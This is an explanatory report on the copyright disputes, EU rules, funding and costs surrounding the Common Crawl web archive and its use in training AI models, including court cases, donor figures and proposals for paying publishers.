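Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies in the same week of June 2025, but they disagreed about why.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup found the training highly transformative and a fair use. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought, but not its permanent library of more than seven million books from pirate sites. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The plaintiffs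 had not claimed that Claude repeated their books to users, so the ruling didn't cover whether that would be lawful.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors sued over Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria also considered training highly transformative, but he gave more weight to market harm. He thought training could be unlawful in many cases, even if no output copied anything, because a model can produce a flood of competing books. Meta won because the authors offered almost no evidence of such harm. Alsup had rejected the same argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well would create competitors.

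In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, by contrast, the Third Circuit affirmed a ruling against an AI developer on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Ross, a start-up, wanted to sell a rival search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from those opinions. A contractor, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, each containing a question and four to six passages labelled by how well they answered it. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

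Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judge reasoned that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, hoping to become a direct competitor.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling matters for chatbots. Madigan (2026), who writes for a group that represents rights holders, argues the point in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had listed ways the case differs from those about chatbots: Ross's system didn't generate text, the headnotes weren't very creative, and Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with most authors.

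Others think the court shouldn't have considered fair use for many headnotes. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect words when there are very few ways to express an idea.

### Two unsettled points about training on the archive

Judges disagree about whether lost licence fees count as market harm. Alsup and Chhabria thought that counting them would be circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law already entitles the owner to charge for that use. Bibas counted them. The law firm FKKS reports that he saw a threat both to Westlaw's business and to Thomson Reuters' chances of licensing its data.

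In the appeal ruling, the Third Circuit based its stated holding on a direct competitor's use for a similar purpose. Mills reads the ruling more broadly, to mean that training isn't fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Courts in New York and California, where the largest AI cases are pending, don't have to follow the Third Circuit.

If judges accept the licensing argument, training on Common Crawl's news pages will be much harder to defend than training on its other pages, because news publishers, unlike most hobbyist bloggers, can point to signed licensing contracts.

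The source of a copy may matter too. Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated library separately from the training that followed. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads from pirate libraries by their final purpose, training. He left open a claim that Meta had also distributed books through its file-sharing software, which can upload files while downloading them.

A developer who downloads a newspaper article from Common Crawl gets it from an organisation that had no licence to distribute it. If a court found that distribution unlawful, publishers could cite Alsup's ruling against the developer. The developer could reply that pirate sites give away books that are normally sold, while the newspaper's server sent the article to Common Crawl without requiring payment.

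*Ross* doesn't help decide whether a developer is responsible for copies that someone else made. A contractor made the copies in that case, but on appeal Ross didn't dispute that it was responsible for them. A developer that uses Common Crawl usually hasn't hired Common Crawl, so the developer is responsible only for its own copying.

### Whether Common Crawl answers for its users

US law can also hold someone responsible for infringement by others. Record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who were sharing music illegally, and a jury awarded the companies $1 billion in 2019. The Supreme Court reversed the finding of liability in *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026. Even a provider that knows about its customers' infringement is now liable for contributing to it only if it intended the infringement, either by encouraging it or by offering a service tailored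 to it.

The ruling weakens one of the publishers' complaints. Tobitt reports that Digital Content Next's June 2026 letter accused Common Crawl of sharing articles with AI companies while knowing that the companies were reproducing them. After *Cox*, publishers would need to show that Common Crawl wanted its users to infringe. They could cite the letter's other allegation, that Common Crawl marketed its datasets to companies for training. That would help only if the training was itself unlawful, and Common Crawl could cite thousands of research papers as evidence that its datasets have other uses.

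*Cox* doesn't protect Common Crawl from claims over its own actions. Cox only carried its customers' traffic, whereas Common Crawl chooses which pages to copy and publishes the copies.

The ruling's reach is already disputed. In *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, Bercu (2026) disagrees with the head of the US Copyright Office and argues that the decision neither endorsed piracy nor severely weakened copyright law. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has used the ruling to try to narrow a lawsuit by film studios. The studios reply that they can still sue a company that intentionally promotes infringement.

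### Bypassed paywalls and missing copyright notices

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) gives plaintiffs two more claims, which don't depend on fair use in the same way.

Section 1201 prohibits bypassing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a work. A robots.txt file doesn't seem to qualify. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the New York cases against OpenAI, dismissed a claim under this section by the publisher Ziff Davis. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to the lawn.

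A paywall that runs as a script in the reader's browser is harder to judge. Publishers can argue that a crawler avoids the paywall by ignoring the script. Common Crawl can argue that the script doesn't control access, because the server has already sent the whole article.

Section 1202 prohibits anyone from removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice, if they know or should know that this will help someone infringe. Common Crawl's WARC files keep each page as the server sent it, including any copyright notices. Developers face more legal risk, because programs that extract a page's main text often drop the footer where the notice appears. A developer whose training is fair use can argue that, because the training did not infringe, removing the notice did not help anyone infringe.

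### Lawsuits over Common Crawl's data

The New York Times featured Common Crawl prominently in its December 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft. It cited the archive's share of GPT-3's training mix and alleged that nytimes.com supplied about 100 million tokens of one filtered dataset made from a 2019 snapshot, enough to make the Times the largest proprietary source in that dataset.

The case now also includes the Daily News, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis. The news organisations have asked the judge for summary judgment, which would decide the main claims without a trial. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026) summarises a version of their brief filed on 16 October. They allege that:

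- Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of the index behind its Bing search engine between 2019 and 2022, then secretly ran a crawler for it
- Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, heard from a researcher at the company about a way past the New York Times paywall
- OpenAI's text extractors removed copyright notices from more than 99 percent of the articles in the case

The judge hasn't ruled on any of this. If the first allegation is true, OpenAI could get the articles from Common Crawl and at least one other source, so removing them from the archive would not have cut off its access.

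Adobe has faced a class action on behalf of authors since December 2025 over its SlimLM language models. It trained them on SlimPajama, a dataset derived partly from Common Crawl.

In October 2026, the music publisher Reservoir sued Anthropic over the lyrics to 853 songs, including some by Joni Mitchell and Johnny Cash. According to PayAuthors' *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026), Reservoir alleges that the lyrics reached Claude's training data through several collections, including Common Crawl, which had copied them from licensed lyrics sites. It alleges this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they lack direct proof. Reservoir also alleges that a recent Claude model still reproduces the songs, and brings claims under both DMCA sections. Anthropic hadn't responded when PayAuthors reported the suit.

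Reservoir's case also shows a weakness in opting out through robots.txt. A lyrics site controls its robots.txt file, but somebody else owns the copyright in the lyrics. If the site allows CCBot, a songwriter's publisher who objects can't edit the file to block it.

No publisher appears to have sued Common Crawl by early December 2026. The closest comparison is Brave, which makes a web browser and runs its own search engine. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that the New York Times and a group of regional newspapers filed suits in November 2026 accusing Brave of selling scraped news to leading AI companies as training data. Like Common Crawl, Brave is an intermediary between publishers and AI developers, but it charges for its data, which counts against it under the first fair-use factor. A ruling against Brave based mainly on selling articles would threaten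 Common Crawl less than one based on supplying them at all.

Publishers may have held back from suing Common Crawl because it has little money compared with OpenAI, even though the potential damages are large. For works registered in time, US law allows $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If each article counted as a separate work, 10,000 articles would mean at least $7.5 million in damages. Courts must waive these damages if a nonprofit archive reasonably believed that its copying was fair use. That protection covers making copies, not distributing them, and Common Crawl would have to persuade a court that it counts as an archive under this rule.

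### The EU's two mining exceptions

The European Union has no general fair-use doctrine, but its 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text or data to find patterns and other information.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any, including commercial |
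| Whether the owner can refuse | No | Yes, by expressly reserving the right |
| How long the copier may keep copies | As long as research requires, including checking results | As long as the mining requires |

The EU's two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, in Articles 3 and 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, apply only to works that the copier can access lawfully. Under Article 4, copyright owners can opt out of mining by reserving their rights. For online material, they have to do this in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means.

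The main court case on these exceptions concerns a dataset built from Common Crawl data. LAION, a German nonprofit, found links to images in Common Crawl's files, downloaded the images from the original sites, and used software to check that each one matched its description. It then published billions of the links with their descriptions, but not the images. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued because one of the images was his. A stock-photo agency had displayed it on a site whose terms of use prohibited automated programs.

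A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. It suggested in passing that a reservation in ordinary English might count as machine-readable, since software could now understand one. The Hamburg appeals court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, holding that both the research exception and the general text and data mining exception covered the copying. The reservation didn't rule out the general exception because Kneschke hadn't shown that software available in 2021, when LAION copied his photograph, could have read the agency's terms and acted on them. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which is pending.

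If the appeals court is right, whether a reservation counts may depend on the year of the copying. A reservation written as an ordinary sentence might have had no effect in 2021 but bind a crawler today, because language models can read it. In a draft titled *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression*, Vaughan (2026), a Common Crawl employee, notes that people rarely define "machine readable" precisely enough to act on. His requirements include whether a program can find the statement, parse it and work out what it means. In 2021, a program could have found and parsed the agency's terms without being able to work out what they meant.

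Robots.txt is easier for a program to read, but it has limits as a way to reserve rights. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court rejected a Dutch publisher's claim against a news-monitoring company, partly because the publisher's robots.txt refused only certain named AI crawlers. On that reasoning, a site that refuses only CCBot may have reserved its rights against Common Crawl and nobody else. For images, *How do data owners say no* (2025) finds that owners signal consent in many ways and that sites often deliver the files through outside cloud services, which makes the signals harder to track.

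Neither exception does much to cover Common Crawl's sharing of its archive, because both permit copying but not publishing the copies. German law lets researchers share copies with a defined group working on the same research, which is far narrower than offering everyone a free download. LAION avoided this problem by publishing links, whereas Common Crawl publishes the text. A permanent archive is also hard to reconcile with Article 4, which lets people keep copies only as long as they need them for text and data mining.

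Common Crawl is based in the United States and makes its copies there, so a European publisher would first have to show that European law applies. This is easier when a developer downloads the files in Europe, because downloading makes a new copy there.

Developers are in a weaker legal position when their models repeat training text. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI, whose models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs. The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics and that the mining exception didn't cover them.

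Common Crawl wants lawmakers to allow text and data mining more widely. In a blog post on proposed changes to UK copyright law, it argues that anyone with the right to read a page should have the right to mine it. It adds that generative AI is "only a tiny slice" of what people do with such mining.

### What the AI Act adds for developers

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect reservations of rights under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training.

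The first duty has no exemption for text that somebody else collected, so a developer who uses Common Crawl would need to know whether the owner of each page had reserved the right to mine it. CCBot obeys robots.txt, but that only partly answers the question. In September 2023, most reputable news sites that refused OpenAI's GPTBot still admitted CCBot. If OpenAI took those pages from Common Crawl and trained on them, the publishers could argue that they had refused OpenAI permission.

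The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, is less demanding. Signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, but only for crawling they do themselves or commission. An earlier draft also called for them to find out how other people's datasets had been collected, but the final version from July 2025 dropped this provision.

The training summary has a similar gap. In the European Commission's template, a developer identifies a large public dataset by its name and a link. For pages it crawled itself, the developer has to list the domains that supplied the most content, generally the top 10 percent. A newspaper whose articles came through Common Crawl will therefore see only "Common Crawl" in the summary, though its own name might have appeared if the developer had crawled the articles itself. The newspaper can search the archive's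 index for its pages, but the index won't show whether they passed the developer's filters.

### What Common Crawl's terms of use permit

Common Crawl can't give anyone permission to use the pages. When Nayak (2025) asked about using the archive in a commercial product, in *Inquiry About Accessing Common Crawl Data for Commercial Use*, Jen English of Common Crawl replied that other people own the copyright in all of its web content and that "we do not and cannot offer a license to the crawled page contents".

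The terms of use govern access to the archive. According to an older Common Crawl FAQ, users generally can't resell access to the service, use the data for anything illegal, or republish the data unless fair use allows it. Commercial use is allowed, as Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel (2018) confirmed to a company that asked, adding that it should follow the terms and not break any law.

Common Crawl's terms leave each user to decide whether a use is lawful. If users get it wrong, an indemnity clause requires them to pay the damages, fines and legal fees that Common Crawl and its staff incur in the cases it covers. A student who trains a small model accepts the same clause as a company worth billions, though only the company could pay a large judgment.

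Publishers want Common Crawl's terms of use to prohibit AI uses. Common Crawl could add this rule, since it sets the terms for its files. Enforcing it would be much harder, because Common Crawl doesn't know who most of its users are, and a user who never saw the terms could deny having agreed to them. The rule also wouldn't bind people who downloaded the files earlier or who use a derived dataset from someone else.

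Copyright law could also prevent Common Crawl from enforcing a ban on training. In 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed claims by X, the social network, against Bright Data, a company that scrapes public web pages. The claims rested partly on X's terms of use. Alsup found that X was trying to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users, which is a matter for copyright law. Common Crawl doesn't own the pages it collects either, so a developer it sued for breaking the ban could raise the same defence.

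A ban might still have some effect. Large companies have lawyers who read terms of use, and a developer that ignored a clear prohibition would find it harder to argue that it had acted in good faith. But a ban would need careful wording, because one on "AI" could also stop people from training spam filters, language identifiers and translation systems, which linguists and small developers have built from the archive for years.

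## Working out who pays and who gains

Common Crawl gives its files away, so the people who download them don't cover the cost of making them. Donors pay Common Crawl's staff, Amazon stores the archive, and site owners supply the pages, which some owners are trying to sell.

### Common Crawl's budget and donors

One family paid for almost all of Common Crawl's first 15 years. Card calculates from tax filings that Elbaz gave about $4 million through his foundation between 2007 and 2022. Microsoft gave $155,000, and nobody else contributed. In 2022 Common Crawl spent only $170,140, according to Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, which collects figures from tax filings.

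Spending rose to $600,149 in 2023, when Skrenta took over and AI companies began to donate, and to $1,326,638 in 2024. The table shows the larger donations. The 2023 amounts come from Common Crawl Foundation's tax return for that year, *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, and the 2024 amounts come from its 2024 return, which Siviq republishes as raw data.

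| Donor | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Elbaz Family Foundation | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Anthropic | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| OpenAI | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Schmidt Foundation | – | $250,000 |
| Stanford University donor-advised fund | $100,000 | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz (venture capital) | $100,000 | – |
| DuckDuckGo (search engine) | $50,000 | – |
| Computer Communications | – | $35,000 |
| Allen Institute for AI | $25,000 | – |
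| Hugging Face | – | $25,000 |
| Microsoft | – | $20,000 |
| Other named donors | $12,500 | $127,500 |
| Donors not named | $10,251 | $10,043 |
| **Total** | **$1,297,751** | **$1,467,543** |

Nearly three-quarters of the 2024 spending paid officers, staff and consultants. Web hosting cost $68,728, and legal fees came to $2,168.

The News Media Alliance used these filings in its April 2026 letter, described in PPC Land (2026). The Alliance wrote that over 60 percent of the money donated in 2024, and at least 8 of the 13 named donors, had direct or close ties to leading generative AI companies or data brokers. Anthropic and OpenAI together gave 34 percent. Microsoft, Hugging Face and a company called Skye Global AI bring the share to 39 percent, and the Schmidt Foundation brings it to 56 percent. Two more technology companies, Anaconda and Constellation Network, bring the total to eight donors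 but only 59 percent, so the Alliance probably counted a ninth.

The claim depends on the gift from the Schmidt Foundation, which the Alliance describes as closely committed to generative AI. Without it, gifts from every donor except the Elbaz foundation add up to only 48 percent. The Alliance's other figure, that Anthropic, OpenAI and the Schmidt Foundation together gave 51 percent of the total, is correct.

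Gifts from Anthropic and OpenAI equalled 83 percent of Common Crawl's spending in 2023 and 38 percent in 2024, according to the filings. In November 2025, Common Crawl described its donations from AI companies as "a small fraction of our overall operating needs", which doesn't fit those figures.

Common Crawl also says that no donor controls what it collects, publishes or removes. A tax return can't show whether this is true, but Common Crawl was open to companies before Anthropic and OpenAI began donating. Nagel confirmed in 2018 that commercial use was allowed, five years before their first gifts. The donations could still make the policy harder to change. Without the two companies' gifts in 2024, Common Crawl's $141,000 surplus would have been a $359,000 deficit. It had enough cash at the end of that year to cover a deficit of that size for about four years.

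### What Amazon contributes

The tax return leaves out the cost of storing the archive and transferring it to users, which may be the largest cost of all. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, covers it under a sponsorship programme. The archive takes up more than 9 petabytes, according to IIPC's *Common Crawl Foundation*. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, roughly what Amazon charges large customers, storage alone would cost $2.2 million a year. That is more than Common Crawl's cash budget for 2024, although Amazon's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

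Common Crawl's "small fraction" claim is easier to defend if storage counts as an operating need. Total needs in 2024 would then be about $3.5 million, of which Anthropic and OpenAI would have covered 14 percent. But this calculation also helps the Alliance's claim, because Amazon, which develops AI models too, would have covered about 62 percent.

Amazon has reasons to host Common Crawl's archive that are unrelated to training its own models. It began hosting the archive as a public dataset in 2012, through a programme that also hosts maps and other scientific data. AWS tells researchers that they need not pay to store their own copy and "only pay for the compute they use", so anyone who processes the archive on Amazon's computers is a paying customer.

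### What a user saves

According to its accounts, Common Crawl had received about $6.9 million in donations by the end of 2024 and had $1.5 million of that left, so it had spent about $5.4 million. That is roughly $52,000 for each of the 104 snapshots from 2013 to 2024 that the Olmo team used. Recent snapshots cost more, about $110,000 each if Common Crawl published one a month in 2024.

A user who would otherwise have collected the same pages therefore saves roughly $50,000 to $110,000 per snapshot. The estimate includes spending on events and other work that a private crawl wouldn't need, but leaves out the cost of Amazon's storage. It also assumes that a newcomer could crawl as cheaply as an organisation with years of practice and a database of 25 billion known URLs, which is unlikely. Old snapshots have no replacement price because nobody can now fetch a page as it was in 2014.

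Downloading a snapshot isn't entirely free, since its 96,500 GB of WARC files would cost about $1,900 a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte. Creston (2022), in *S3 download cost from CommonCrawl*, asked the mailing list whether he could download a month's archive without "bankrupting myself". Without Amazon's sponsorship, the transfer would cost between $4,800 and $8,700 at 5 to 9 cents per gigabyte, a typical range for cloud providers.

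Users then have to filter what they download. The Olmo team's first round of filtering cost about $11,300 in rented computing for all 104 snapshots, or about $110 each. Staff time costs far more. If three engineers on $200,000 a year spent six months building a pipeline, they would be paid $300,000 in total, several times the cost of crawling one snapshot.

A developer who starts from a filtered dataset such as FineWeb avoids most of that expense too. The shared filtering may therefore be worth more to small teams than the shared crawl, though it depends on the crawl.

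The biggest savings go to people who need a small part of the web, such as the pages in Malayalam. Someone collecting pages at random would fetch about 4,800 for each one in Malayalam. A crawler that followed links between Malayalam sites would fetch far fewer, but its operator would first have to find those sites. Searching Common Crawl's index for them costs at most a few dollars.

### Who could manage without the archive

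If Common Crawl closed, the largest AI companies would lose little, because they run their own crawlers and have years of stored pages. Google also has an advantage that is hard to buy. Many sites depend on its search engine for readers, so they can't risk blocking its crawler, while a new company's crawler offers them nothing in return.

The archive has helped newcomers compete with such companies before. It supplied 60 percent of GPT-3's training mix in 2020, when OpenAI was much smaller. Tobitt reports that Mozilla's researchers concluded generative AI in its current form would probably not exist without Common Crawl. That is close to what Elbaz hoped for when he worried about Google's hold on web data. OpenAI is now a large company with its own busy crawler, so it no longer needs the help that a newcomer would.

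Free text removes only one obstacle for newcomers. Card notes that a single training run can cost tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. A start-up that can afford $50 million for computing could also pay $110,000 for a crawl, though blocks by site owners might be harder to overcome. The archive probably makes the most difference to people training small models or doing research that needs little computing.

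Universities and smaller-language projects benefit from Common Crawl. Smith and colleagues' translated sentences, the MoganBert-TR team's Turkish pages and most of the text that the CommonLID volunteers labelled came from the archive. None of these projects could easily have crawled billions of pages to find the ones it needed.

Common Crawl also benefits people who audit training data. Researchers have traced gender and racial bias in older language models, such as GloVe, to the text they were trained on. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti write in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* that such work has become harder as datasets have grown and developers have disclosed less about them. But anyone can still download and study one major source, Common Crawl. If developers switched entirely to private crawls, auditors would have nothing comparable to inspect.

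These losses would come gradually, because copies of old snapshots and derived datasets would stay in circulation. A linguist could keep using text from 2024, but a developer who needed text about events after the closure would have to crawl for it or buy it.

Research use is the strongest part of Common Crawl's case for open data. If Common Crawl has spent $5.4 million and more than 12,000 papers cite it, the archive cost about $450 per paper. A citation doesn't prove that a paper needed the archive, and some of the papers are about the language models that publishers object to. But even if only one paper in ten depended on it, the cost would be about $4,500 per paper that did, still cheap for research that required a web crawl.

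Common Crawl's data is free both to students and to companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and the figures don't justify charging them the same. Common Crawl's reason is that open data should be open to everyone. It can give away its own work, but publishers dispute its right to do so with the pages it copies from them.

### What publishers bear

Publishers say a free archive damages the market for licences. In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the News/Media Alliance calls the archive a "backdoor" and says it harms members' ability to license articles to AI developers. Digital Content Next argues Common Crawl helps AI companies build "competing or substitutive products".

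There is a market for licensing news to AI companies. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, keeps a running list of publishers' deals and lawsuits, including a suit against OpenAI that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled with a commercial deal. In DW Akademie's *Generative AI is an Existential Threat to Journalism*, the Alliance says that such agreements help its case in court because they prove that companies will pay for news.

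The deals also show that the archive hasn't destroyed the market for licences, since companies signed them while Common Crawl's files were free. It may have lowered the price, particularly for old articles, because a developer who already has a newspaper's stories from 2015 has less reason to pay for them. Common Crawl competes much less with licences for today's news, because its copies are days or weeks old and cover only a sample of each site. Testing the effect on prices would require comparing deals signed by similar publishers with many and few articles in the archive, which is difficult because most deals are private.

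A publisher's loss also depends on what a developer would have done without Common Crawl. If the developer would have fetched the same articles with its own crawler, the archive caused the publisher no additional loss. The harm is clearest for a publisher that blocked OpenAI's crawler in 2023 but still allowed CCBot, because OpenAI could get the publisher's articles from the archive without negotiating for them.

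Evidence that AI products compete with publishers is easier to find, but it reveals little about the archive's role. PPC Land reports that in July 2025 Anthropic crawled 38,000 pages for every visit it sent to a publisher, and OpenAI 1,091. These ratios don't count readers who asked a chatbot instead of visiting a publisher. Common Dreams' *'Elite Crime Spree'* (2026) presents unsealed court documents as proof that AI companies planned to replace journalists with products built on their work. The article is openly hostile to the companies, and evidence of a plan doesn't show how many readers publishers lost.

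A publisher might hope to gain visibility in return, because a model trained on its articles may mention it. PPC Land cites research from early 2026 in which publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost 23.1 percent of their monthly visits, with no matching fall in how often AI products cited them. Blocking may have driven readers away, or publishers already losing readers may have been more likely to block. The research covers AI crawlers in general. Common Crawl has no search service or chatbot to send readers to publishers, so any benefit from allowing CCBot would have to come indirectly, through the archive's users.

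The best-documented harm to publishers is loss of control. A publisher can't choose who downloads its articles, and removing them from the index leaves them in the files. It is also up to publishers to opt out. Digital Content Next objects that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", meaning that Common Crawl should ask before copying. Asking the owners of all 34 million domains in a snapshot would be impractical, and most would probably never reply. Requiring permission would therefore shrink the archive far more than the publishers' withdrawal would.

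Publishers can't expect much compensation from Common Crawl either, because it has little money compared with the companies that use its archive. Its assets at the end of 2024 were about $1.5 million, a fifth of the minimum statutory damages for infringing 10,000 separately registered articles.

### Ways to share the cost

Baack argues that those companies should support the archive and document how they use it. Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* quotes him as saying that Common Crawl has made generative AI more transparent but needs careful use, which is "often lacking among AI builders".

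The donor lists support his complaint. Google made C4 and NVIDIA made Nemotron-CC from Common Crawl, but neither company is among the named donors in 2023 or 2024. The Allen Institute, which documented its use of the archive in detail, gave $25,000. Anthropic gave $250,000, a small fraction of the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay in its settlement with book authors. OpenAI also gave $250,000, and it hasn't published a breakdown of its training data since GPT-3. Larger gifts would keep the archive running and could pay for removing pages, but they wouldn't pay the people who wrote those pages.

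The other proposals differ in who would pay and who would lose access.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who might lose access or income |
|---|---|---|
| Terms that bar AI training | Common Crawl, through enforcement costs and perhaps lost donations | Developers who follow the terms and have no crawler |
| Machine-readable licences | Anyone who uses pages that carry a price | Users who can't pay |
| A collecting body | AI developers, through a shared fee | Small developers without an exemption, and owners who don't join |
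| A publicly funded crawl | Taxpayers | Owners, who would still go unpaid |

The publishers' main demand is a ban on training. Even if Common Crawl could lawfully enforce one, it would hurt the wrong developers most. A large company could keep using its own crawler, while a university training a small Turkish model would have to stop or find another source. Common Crawl could exempt noncommercial research, but a company might then train on a dataset or model that a university had released. The Alliance's president wants users to avoid all commercial use of publishers' content unless the publisher permits it, which would also affect translation tools and search engines.

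To collect money directly, some publishers have also added search-only contracts to their websites' terms and plan to sue AI companies that don't pay for other scraping (Ponsford, 2026, *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*). A developer that gets the pages from Common Crawl never visits the site, so it can argue that it never accepted those terms. The publisher would then have to bill Common Crawl, which can't afford to pay.

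A site could publish its conditions and price in a licence that programs can read and that stays with each page when it is copied. Developers would then pay for the pages they wanted and leave out the rest. The preference labels that the IETF is drafting cover permission but not price. Common Crawl's files could hold a machine-readable licence in the same places as a preference label, though Common Crawl couldn't afford to pay the fees itself.

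As a simpler first step, the Alliance has asked that Common Crawl list publishers' licensing contacts in the opt-out registry. This would cost almost nothing and exclude nobody, but it would only help with developers who already wanted to pay.

A collecting body would spare developers from negotiating with each site. Music rights societies such as GEMA work this way, charging a fee and dividing it among their members. News publishers are moving towards collective licensing. The Alliance says it already helps arrange collective licences. Stanciuc (2026), in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*, reports that SPUR, a coalition setting standards for how AI companies use and pay for news, gained more than 40 members in October 2026.

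Dividing the money would be difficult. Suppose ten AI companies each paid $10 million a year, and the body split the $100 million equally among the 2.2 billion pages in a snapshot. Each page would earn about 4.5 cents, and spam would earn as much per page as reporting. An average host, with 53 pages, would receive $2.41, probably less than it would cost to send the payment, while a newspaper with 500,000 pages would receive about $23,000. If the body paid only its members, and they owned 1 percent of the pages, the newspaper would get about $2.3 million as a member. Membership rules would therefore matter as much as the size of the fee, and large publishers would be best placed to write them.

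Governments could pay for a crawl instead, as the European Union has done with the Open Web Index, a shared index of web pages meant to give search engines and other services an alternative to big companies' private indexes. Judging by Common Crawl's costs, a crawl of similar size would cost about $3.5 million a year, including storage at Amazon's prices, or less than one cent for each person in the EU. A publicly funded crawl wouldn't depend on gifts from AI companies, and a public body could admit small developers on the same terms as universities.

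A government crawl wouldn't settle the dispute with publishers, who could refuse its crawler in robots.txt just as they refuse CCBot. Unlike Common Crawl, a government could pay publishers for licences from the same budget. But at the newspaper's rate of $4.50 a page in the collecting-body example, licensing even a million articles would cost $4.5 million, more than running the crawl for a year.
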